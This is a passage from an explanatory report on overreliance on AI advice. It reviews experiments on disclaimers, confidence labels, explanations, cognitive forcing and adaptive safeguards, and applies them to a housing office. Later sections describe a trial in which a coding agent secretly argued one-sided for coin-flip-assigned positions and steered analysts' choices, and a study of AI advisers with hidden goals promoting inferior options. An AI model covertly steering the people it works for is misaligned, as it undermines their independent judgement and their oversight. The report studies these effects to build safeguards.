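The implicit answer had its clearest effect on the jar task, where people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. If any movement towards the AI's number counts as reliance, they resisted 43 percent of the bad advice instead of 15 percent, but used only 67 percent of the good advice instead of 91 percent. Some probably skipped the arithmetic because the bonus was only a few cents.

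People were poor at judging whether they had relied on the AI appropriately. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the AI than after they made the right choice. A safeguard that asks people to double-check only when they feel unsure would therefore miss many of these mistakes.

### Confidence scores

Unlike a disclaimer, which is the same for every answer, a confidence score is supposed to show which answers need checking. This works only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80 percent of answers given with 80 percent confidence are right.

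Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested the effect of misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five. Advice with helpful labels raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for advice with misleading labels.

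Misleading confidence labels increased both overreliance and underreliance. Fregosi and colleagues measured overreliance as the ratio of right first answers that people abandoned for wrong advice to those they kept. It was 0.14 with helpful labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. Underreliance, measured as the ratio of right advice that people rejected to right advice that corrected their mistakes, rose far more, from 0.54 to 6.29. People who got a puzzle wrong and then saw the right answer marked "low confidence" mostly kept their wrong answer.

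Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, since they rated that advice as slightly less useful. A simpler explanation is that they followed the labels. When the AI was wrong, the misleading label was always "high", so the experiment can't separate a reaction to bad calibration from a reaction to the word "high". It also had no group that saw the advice without labels, so it doesn't show that confidence labels are better than none. The helpful and misleading labels came with different puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed to the results.

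Another experiment suggests that most people don't notice when an AI system's confidence is miscalibrated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared groups whose AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Only 26 percent of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29 percent of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident. The rate of misuse, a measure of overreliance, was 41 percent in the overconfident group and 28 percent in the well-calibrated group.

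An organisation therefore can't rely on its staff to correct for a bad score, and has to check the score against cases with known answers before displaying it. If the housing office's AI reports 95 percent confidence in its recommendations on 1,000 carefully checked claims, about 50 of those recommendations should be wrong if the score is accurate. If 150 are wrong, showing the score would probably make caseworkers accept more errors.

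### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let people check an AI's reasoning and reject advice that rests on a bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the study of acute respiratory failure described earlier, tested whether they do. Half of the clinicians saw only the AI's predictions. The other half also saw image-based explanations, which showed which parts of the image the AI had relied on. When clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI.

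Deliberately biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that accuracy did not recover when the clinicians were shown explanations. The explanations should have exposed the bias, since the images showed, for instance, that a model was relying on low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with why someone can't breathe.

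The evidence against the advice was on the screen, but it made little difference. This may be because such an image shows which area influenced the model's prediction but not why that area mattered. The clinician has to notice that the area is irrelevant, infer that the model is flawed and then discount a prediction that may still look plausible. Jabbour has called for explanations of why a model decides as it does, in terms clinicians can understand.

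Explanations can also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance.

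The effect of an explanation may depend on the reader's expertise and on when they see it. In the research that Columbia DBMI describes, physicians tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt its reasoning as their own. But physicians deferred especially strongly to explanations they saw before forming a view, which is one argument for making people decide first.

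### Cognitive forcing

People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice can compare the two, and the advice can't influence their first look at the evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance on a simulated AI. Organisations could reasonably have taken this as support for making staff record their own view first.

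*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in the heart-sound experiment described earlier. Half of the 48 physicians classified each recording as normal or abnormal before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Everyone heard four blocks of ten recordings. The AI was right on 90 percent of the first block, 60 percent of the second, 50 percent of the third and none of the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a visualisation of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was failing.

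Deciding first made no overall difference to accuracy, and it didn't help physicians notice the decline. When the researchers asked directly, 33 percent of the physicians who had decided first said they had noticed it, compared with 42 percent of the others.

In the last block, the physicians who decided first did 13 points worse than the others. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points either way, so the experiment doesn't establish that deciding first does harm. It does suggest that deciding first is weak protection against wrong advice. The physicians who did so gave up right answers after seeing wrong advice, even though their unaided accuracy held steady throughout, which shows they had not lost their ability to judge the recordings.

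A loss of confidence may help explain this result. Over the experiment, the physicians became less confident even in the answers they gave before seeing any advice, although those answers did not become less accurate. The researchers had told every participant that the AI was 96 percent accurate in validation. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who kept disagreeing with such a system may have concluded that their own hearing was at fault, but they did not design the experiment to test this explanation.

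The choice of measure could explain only part of the difference between these results and those from 2021. Buçinca and her co-authors reported on overreliance, while Schlicker and colleagues reported on accuracy. A safeguard can reduce overreliance without improving accuracy if people also reject more correct advice. But this can't explain the results of the last block, where the AI was always wrong and each question had only two answers, so rejecting the advice meant answering correctly. In that block, the physicians who decided first accepted 48 percent of the wrong advice, and the others accepted 35 percent.

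A more promising explanation is that the physicians in the comparison group, who saw the AI's answer first, still had to listen to the recording before they could respond. Asking people for their own answer first may add little when they already have to engage with the evidence. A caseworker in the housing office can accept a recommendation without opening the claimant's file, so having to give her own answer first could change her behaviour much more.

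The inclusion of trainees probably doesn't explain the conflict, since experience did not affect the results. The AI's rapid collapse might explain it, because it makes the experiment a better test of whether deciding first protects people from a collapsing system than of whether deciding first helps them catch occasional errors.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the rearrest predictions also suggests that deciding first changes how much people rely on an AI more than it changes how well they choose when to rely on it.

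### Safeguards that respond to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested safeguards that changed with the user's trust, because people who doubt an AI need different help from people who believe everything it produces. Each participant made 30 decisions with a simulated AI, answering before and after seeing its advice. Participants then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing written cases.

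The trust ratings predicted well what people did next. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

When a user's trust was below 5, Srinivasan and Thomason showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer. When it was above 8, they showed a counter-explanation giving reasons the answer might be wrong. They tested this with doctors using a calibrated AI, laypeople using a calibrated AI, and laypeople using an overconfident one. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13 to 31 percent. The sum of the underreliance and overreliance rates fell by 9 to 38 percent, so any rise in overreliance was smaller than the drop in underreliance. When trust was high, counter-explanations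 reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent and the sum of the two rates by 19 to 36 percent. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases.

The 38 percent figure is the best result from any setting, and it covers only cases where trust was low and the person had initially disagreed with the AI. Across all disagreements, counter-explanations helped less.

Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes did harm. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. Laypeople with an overconfident AI did worse at moments of high trust when they saw constant counter-explanations than when they saw no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations lose faith in them after encountering many misleading ones, or stop reading them closely.

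They also tested pauses, but only with laypeople using a calibrated AI. When trust was high, a ten-second wait between the advice and the final decision reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, they showed a false message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, but this had little effect. A pause gives people time to reconsider advice they are about to accept, but no new reason to believe an AI they distrust.

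In a further test, laypeople worked with the language model Llama 3.1 instead of a simulation. Adaptive explanations cut underreliance from 65 to 44 percent when trust was low, and overreliance from 56 to 42 percent when it was high.

These results are promising, but the groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each condition. The comparisons are also less reliable than they appear, because a person who distrusts the AI throughout contributes many low-trust moments while others contribute none. An explanation can also change how much people trust the AI later, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of people.

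The method would be hard to use in the housing office. Caseworkers don't learn the right answer after each claim, and they would soon tire of rating their trust 25 times a day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of inferring trust from the record of each session instead. The best method's estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.51, and no method reliably identified the moments of high or low trust.

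On-screen behaviour might be a more practical trigger for a safeguard. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers. Participants who overrelied on the chatbot often pasted in its text and didn't read the task carefully at the start. The researchers have not yet tested a safeguard that responds to these habits.

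Srinivasan and Thomason point out that high trust may be reasonable if the AI is much more accurate than the user. The housing office's AI is right more often than its caseworkers are, so counter-explanations shown to caseworkers who trust it might lead them to reject good advice.

### Training users

Training is supposed to work by teaching people in advance how an AI fails and how to check it. The Lahore trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows that flawed advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

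*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports a different approach, an exercise that brought people's confidence in their own predictions closer to how often they were right. People then used their own confidence and the AI's more rationally. But their reliance on the AI became more appropriate only on some measures, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that the exercise also improved people's first answers, which would have left less for the AI to add.

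That might still be worth having, because a caseworker who makes better decisions on her own is less vulnerable to wrong advice, even if she uses the advice no better than before. An evaluator who measured only reliance would miss this benefit, so a study of training should also record first answers.

### How far the evidence goes

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases with no explicit effect. They list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the positive influences. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did explanations based on similar examples or on the features of a case.

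The tally's five negative influences include difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which are conditions people work under rather than safeguards that backfired. The tally also gives small and large effects the same weight. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The search for studies ended in December 2025, so the positive entry for cognitive forcing predates the heart-sound experiment.

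The adaptive explanations have the broadest support of these safeguards because they helped both laypeople and doctors and reduced both kinds of error together. But that evidence comes from one research team and from tasks where users learned the right answer immediately. Studies also support short pauses for laypeople who trust the AI when answering science questions, and disclaimers for new users solving logic problems. Accurate confidence scores can help laypeople with puzzles. The evidence for professionals is thinner and more discouraging, since image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model, and physicians using a failing model were not protected by deciding first.

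None of these experiments tested the housing office's written reason. It resembles cognitive forcing, but it comes after the advice, when a caseworker may already have decided and be looking for a justification. It also resembles the implicit answer, because it makes accepting advice more work than ignoring it. In the jar experiment, that extra work led people to reject good advice as well as bad. The written reason is most likely to help if caseworkers now accept recommendations without opening the file and would have to open it to find a reason.

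## Measuring influence on questions with no single right answer

The experiments on safeguards used questions with right answers, so researchers could count how often people accepted wrong advice. Some of the housing office's decisions, such as whether to backdate the late claim after a bereavement, have no single right answer. If the AI recommends refusing and the caseworker refuses, nobody can call this overreliance, because either answer is defensible. Measures that need an answer key, such as RAIR and RSR, don't apply either.

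Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that research on overreliance generally assumes a known right answer. Even when no right answer exists, an evaluator can measure *deferral*, which means letting the AI's preference settle a decision.

### Assigning the AI's preference at random

Agreement between people and an AI is weak evidence of deferral, since people might have made the same choice anyway. To test for deferral, the evaluator can flip a coin to decide which option the AI favours. The AI's preference is then unrelated to the merits of the claim or the caseworker's own opinions. If caseworkers' choices differ depending on which option the AI favoured, and the difference is too large to be chance, the AI's preference must have caused it.

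Suppose there are two options, A and B, and people follow the AI a share *f* of the time in both groups. When the AI favours A, a share *f* of people choose A. When it favours B, a share *f* choose B, which leaves 1 − *f* choosing A. The gap between the groups in how often people choose A is:

*f* − (1 − *f*) = 2*f* − 1

If the AI has no influence, people will match its preference half the time by chance, and the gap will be zero. If they match it 86 percent of the time and go against it 14 percent of the time, the gap is 72 percentage points.

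The gap is smaller than the share who follow the AI because some people would have chosen the same option anyway. In 100 decisions with a gap of 72 points, 72 would go whichever way the AI leans. The other 28 would come out the same regardless, but the coin flip that sets the recommendation matches half of them by luck, so 86 decisions agree with the AI in total. This assumes nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the AI recommends. If some people do, the AI must be swaying more than 72 decisions to produce the same gap.

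The formula also works when people follow the AI more often in one direction than the other. Suppose the housing office's caseworkers backdate 70 percent of late claims when the AI recommends backdating and 40 percent when it recommends refusing, a gap of 30 points. They follow the AI 70 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second. Putting the average, 65 percent, into the formula also gives 30 points.

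This gap measures the effect of reversing the AI's preference, which is different from the effect of having an AI. To learn what caseworkers would do unaided, the office would need a third group that gets no recommendation. The office should use copies of closed claims, as in the planted-error study.

### The Anthropic trial

In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published a trial of this kind at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their paper, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, explains that people usually assume experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as writing and running code. The researchers wanted to know whether this assumption is true.

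The researchers asked 50 professional data analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts specialised in causal inference, working out from data whether one thing causes another. About 40 percent of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or end it. The board would consider the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but had not defined productivity.

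Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four choices before making a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes both options in each choice as reasonable. But each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to change whether it met the board's threshold.

For each analyst, separate coin flips decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to treat this *lean* as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions prohibited lying, inventing data and hiding unfavourable results, and allowed the agent to change position if the evidence clearly contradicted the lean. The analysts did not know about the leans.

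### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the option the agent leaned towards 86 percent of the time. The table shows the rate for each choice, as reported in the Chinese news article *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026), and the gap that the formula above would give.

| Choice | Options | Followed the lean | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
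| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | Changes since enrolment, or current levels with statistical adjustment | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% | 62 points |

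Across all four, the gap was 72 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 83. Even a gap of 60 points would mean the agent's lean determined most of the choices.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54 percent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 percent when it favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). The lean also appeared to make analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could be due to chance (*p* = 0.110).

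The agent may still have influenced the final decision, despite the weaker result. The recommendation depended largely on whether the analysts' estimate passed the board's threshold, and the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. Among the analysts who recommended either extending or discontinuing the service, the leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 percent of recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance, so it needs confirming in another trial.

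Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection from the agent's influence. In the 38 cases where an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view, the analyst switched sides 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code but argued for different options on two of the choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

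An organisation could easily miss this influence if it only recorded who made each decision. In a June 2026 analysis of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. The analysts in the trial were also formally in charge of every choice, but the agent's preference usually prevailed.

### How the analysts explained their choices

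Afterwards, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had picked each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

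The low number of analysts who mentioned the agent is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem, because the questionnaire asked why they chose an option, not where they got the idea. An analyst who found the agent's argument convincing could honestly answer by repeating it. The ownership rating is also hard to interpret, since the analysts did make the final recommendation and the agent's direct effect on it was uncertain.

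Still, neither these explanations nor the analysts' confidence would have shown a manager how much the agent had influenced the work. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation), analysts who followed all four leans averaged 71, and those who departed from at least one averaged 73. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial.

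People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

### Fewer serious errors

The agent seems to have helped with the parts of the task that did have right answers. Three of the 50 analysts who used it (6 percent) made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without AI (55 percent). The agent's users also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes compared with 90.

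The difference in errors is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show that the agent caused it. The analysts chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill, motivation or familiarity with the tools. A fair test would randomly assign analysts to work with or without the agent.

If the benefit is real, banning the agent to protect analysts' independence could lead to more broken analyses. The benefit could also mislead an organisation that checks its analysts' work for errors. It might find very few and conclude that human judgement was working well, even though the agent was making most of the judgement calls.

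### How far the result carries

The most important limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. An agent that set out both options fairly might have had much less influence. But ordinary agents also favour some options without being told to. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts were experienced in the methods but new to farming. Someone who had advised farmers for ten years might have firm views on how to measure productivity. The housing office's caseworkers know their subject much better than these analysts knew farming, so the gap could be smaller there. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years' professional experience or less, so the trial is weaker evidence about very experienced analysts than the word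 "experts" suggests.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the data, so the delay is a reason for caution about the borderline results. It matters less for the 72-point effect, which is too large for a small change in the analysis to remove.

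### Persuasion or going along

The agent argued openly, in writing, and under instructions not to falsify anything, so the analysts could have read its arguments, thought them over and agreed. Some commentators still saw the result as a form of mind control, and 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind making a misleading comparison to subliminal manipulation.

When two options are both defensible and an analyst has no view, it is reasonable to choose the one with a good argument behind it. Colleagues often influence each other this way. But other analysts heard an honest case for the opposite option, and most of them accepted it. An analyst who hears the case for only one option may be sincerely persuaded without having weighed both. In the trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The researchers attributed its influence to "making the case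 for only one option".

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the analysts were supposed to contribute. Most of them gave the board a competent estimate based on defensible methods, but if the board wanted their own judgement about how to measure productivity, it mostly got the result of a coin flip. Herdağdelen and colleagues conclude that a signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence that someone exercised independent judgement.

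The results don't show whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. On 39 percent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks like going along, although people can think carefully without typing anything. But passivity can't explain the whole result, because even if the analysts followed the lean on all of those decisions, they must have followed it on more than three quarters of the others to reach 86 percent overall.

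An evaluator could separate the two explanations by varying the arguments as well as the preference. In the housing office, one group of caseworkers would see only a recommendation on the late claim, another would see it with a good argument, and a third with an irrelevant one. If the gap between opposite recommendations is 30 points with a good argument and 28 with none, caseworkers are mostly deferring to the recommendation. If the gap falls to 5 points with no argument, the reasons matter. A further group that saw the best case for each option would show how much of the influence comes from hearing only one side.

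The office could also give caseworkers a similar claim a week later, without an AI recommendation. A caseworker who was persuaded that grief can excuse an eight-month delay should apply the same reasoning again, while one who only went along with the AI would be more likely to return to her usual practice. This test isn't conclusive, because a caseworker might repeat her earlier decision just to be consistent. To help rule that out, the office could change a fact that the AI's argument depends on. For example, if the AI recommended backdating because the claimant was too distressed to deal with paperwork, the new claimant could be someone who had filed several other forms that month. A caseworker who had understood the argument should notice that it no longer applies.

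When a question has a best option, researchers can measure whether persuasion moves people away from it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be the best. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse one, and they shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. Between 79 and 87 percent of the people who used these advisers for financial decisions still called them helpful. The inferior options included a product that did not exist, so the trial tested resistance to bad advice, whereas the analysts faced honest but one-sided advice.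 Still, the results suggest that asking users whether an adviser helped them is a poor way to detect harmful influence.

### When many teams use the same model

The coin flips gave different analysts' agents different preferences. In ordinary use, agents built on the same model will tend to have the same preferences, as the 91 percent figure suggests. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that this could create a false consensus, in which many teams reach the same conclusion because they used the same model. They also worry that it could make AI safety reviews less independent.

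Suppose ten teams evaluate the farm advisory service, and each would normally be equally likely to pick either option on each of the four choices. There are 16 possible combinations, so a team has about a 6 percent chance of picking any particular one. If all ten use agents with the same preferences and follow them 86 percent of the time, each team's chance of matching the agent's combination is 0.86⁴, or 55 percent. We would then expect five or six of the ten to produce the same analysis. The board might take this as strong confirmation, even though much of the agreement came from one model. The calculation treats the four choices as independent. If some teams follow the agent on everything, even more of the analyses could match.

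Human researchers often disagree about choices like these, and their beliefs can influence which methods they use. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examines a project in which many teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Teams opposed to immigration tended to choose different measures and sets of countries from teams in favour of it, and their estimates differed accordingly. Giving two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief barely changed their average estimates, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for each agent.

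That stability is useful because an agent that ignores its user's politics won't skew an analysis to suit them. But when human teams disagree, readers can see that the answer depends on debatable choices. If every team uses the same agent, readers may lose that warning even though the choices are just as debatable. Turner recommends that analysts be able to explain how their conclusions would change under alternative choices. In the farm example, an agent could run all 16 combinations and report how many pass the board's threshold.

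The housing office can look for the same problem by running its AI on a range of late claims and checking whether it consistently favours one answer. If the AI nearly always recommends refusing late claims made after a bereavement, and caseworkers tend to follow it, the office will have a strict bereavement policy that no manager chose. Consistency may be desirable, since claimants in the same circumstances should get the same decision. But in that case the managers should choose the policy themselves and tell caseworkers what it is.

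## What interviews, observation and surveys can show

The planted-error test showed that the housing office's caseworkers accept 52 percent of wrong recommendations, but not why. Some caseworkers may be too rushed to open the file. Others may wrongly believe that the AI has already compared the payslip with tax records. A few may notice the mistake but accept it because their manager questions every override. More time per claim would help the rushed caseworkers but not those who fear their manager. The office has to talk to caseworkers and watch them work before it can choose a remedy.

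### Interviews about particular decisions

It is better to ask a caseworker about a recent claim than to ask whether she checks the AI's recommendations, because almost everyone knows the right answer to the general question. The interviewer can show her the claim and ask what she looked at, when she saw the recommendation and what would have made her reject it. The interviewer can then ask what would have happened if she had rejected it, which lets her talk about targets and managers without having to complain about them. The interviewer should come from outside the office.

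Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the AI had done well so far. Some had deliberately chosen not to check. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't been checking carefully, including one who noticed when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

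A caseworker can't tell an interviewer that she accepted a wrong recommendation if she never found out it was wrong. The interviewer should bring some of her past claims with known answers, including ones where she accepted a wrong recommendation, and let her explain each decision before revealing the answer. People also forget, and they may sincerely give reasons that leave out the AI, as most of the analysts in the Anthropic trial did. Interviewing within a day or two, with the file open, helps with forgetting more than with these omissions.

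Researchers compare the answers by *coding* them, or sorting them into categories. For accepted errors, the office might use "didn't open the evidence", "opened it but missed the conflict", "saw the conflict but thought the AI knew better" and "saw the conflict but didn't feel free to override", and add others as caseworkers give unexpected answers. It should separately code whether the decision was sensible given what the caseworker knew. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* describes an AI that is almost always right advising a person who is right 60 percent of the time. Following the AI when she is unsure is a reasonable strategy, even when its advice turns out to be wrong.

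Two people should code the answers independently. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 85 percent of answers and would agree on 40 percent by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. A high kappa means that the categories are clear, but the caseworkers' accounts may still be wrong, and both coders may believe them.

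A few interviews can uncover a common problem but can't measure how common it is. If five of the office's 20 caseworkers share a false belief about the AI, there is a 95 percent chance that eight interviewees chosen at random will include at least one of them. If only two share it, the chance is 65 percent.

### Think-aloud sessions

In a think-aloud session, people describe what they are thinking while they do a task, so the researcher depends less on their memory. The researcher should stick to neutral prompts such as "What are you looking at now?" Asking "Are you going to open the payslip?" would suggest to the caseworker that they should open it. Even with neutral prompts, talking can slow people down or make them more careful, so the office shouldn't treat the share of errors caught in these sessions as its normal rate.

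Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, recorded 20 professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes with an AI coding agent to build a prototype model to predict which employees would leave, a task the company had used in hiring data scientists. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a plausible substitute.

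An agent given only the instructions tended to do this badly. It might label people as leavers because they worked long hours, then train a model to predict that label from the same hours. Such a model can score above 90 percent without revealing anything about who leaves. Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the participants who trained them noticed it.

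Two researchers coded how each person planned, carried out and reviewed the work, and agreed on 91 percent of these codes (κ = 0.84). They also rated how much of the decision-making each person had kept, on a five-point scale from full automation to full human involvement. These ratings matched in only half of the sessions but never differed by more than one point, and the researchers settled the differences by discussion. Even with a recording and a running commentary, it is hard to judge exactly how much someone has delegated.

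People who delegated more tended to complete more of the task but understand their own work less well. Involvement had a correlation of −0.59 with completeness and 0.73 with understanding. Two designers with little data-science experience handed in complete work and then scored zero on questions about it.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but their evidence is weaker here. Participants who left the coding to the agent averaged 52 percent for validity, compared with 62 percent for those who steered it themselves. The researchers did not test this gap statistically because they regard the codes as interpretations. A similar gap between people who understood their work well and those who didn't could be due to chance.

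Four of the eight participants with the most data-science expertise challenged the agent's work when they reviewed it, and none of the other 12 did. Those four finished an average of only 16 percent of the task. Three other experts scored zero for understanding, including one who had handed the work to three subagents, which took so long that there was no time left to review the result. The time limit probably exaggerates how much checking reduces the amount completed, because the original hiring task allowed several days.

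The commentary also showed that careful reading can achieve very little. One designer said she "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading. In a separate exercise without AI, all 20 participants criticised a plan and an analysis with planted flaws. Seventy percent objected that the analysis left out people who didn't use the software it was about, which was clear from the text. Nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative correlation when the figure was practically zero. They had to compare the claim with the number to catch that. In the housing office, the researcher should therefore listen for a caseworker comparing the wage in the AI's summary with the wage on the payslip, and shouldn't count reading the summary as a check.

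A think-aloud session can suggest a cause, which an experiment can then test. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used think-aloud sessions to identify features of a chatbot's answers that seemed to affect reliance, then varied those features in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

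### Watching people at work

Think-aloud sessions take people away from the telephone, the queue and their colleagues. An observer who sits in the housing office for a few days can see how these affect decisions. For each claim, the observer might note which documents the caseworker opened before deciding, whether they rang the claimant or asked a colleague, and what interrupted them. The visit should include a busy day, such as the last day of the month, when caseworkers are trying to meet their targets.

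Observation is especially good for finding workarounds, which people may not think to mention or may prefer to keep quiet about. If the office introduced the written reason, an observer could see whether caseworkers paste in a stock sentence or reject recommendations to avoid giving a reason. Some workarounds are worth keeping, such as a handwritten list of the tenancy agreements that the AI usually misreads. That list could be the office's best safeguard, but new recruits won't have it.

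Observers should code what people do with the evidence, because how busy people look is a poor guide to how carefully they work. Users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues associated careless use with writing short prompts, skimming summaries and watching videos while the agent worked. But a short prompt can also be efficient, and a user can have a long conversation with the agent while doing little more than telling it to fix whatever just failed.

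People tend to behave better when someone is watching. Observers can reduce this problem by staying for several days and by comparing what they saw with system logs from days when nobody was there. Observation is also a slow way to count missed errors, because a caseworker receives only two or three wrong recommendations a day and the observer usually won't know which ones they are.

### Lessons from Microsoft's product research

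Some overreliance comes from false beliefs about what a system does, like the belief in Fargo that the software had searched the banks' surveillance photos. In the talk *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu reports that most people in Microsoft's user research, including advanced users, thought of generative AI as a kind of web search. They were not inclined to verify its output, and many found it difficult when they tried.

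Vorvoreanu points out that users seem to have learned from disclaimers that AI output may be incorrect, but that the usual disclaimer doesn't mention that it may also be incomplete. An interviewer will therefore learn very little by asking caseworkers whether the AI can make mistakes, because they will say yes. She could instead ask what information the AI used for a particular recommendation and what it might have left out. She could also show caseworkers several claims, ask which the AI is likely to get wrong, and compare their answers with its actual errors.

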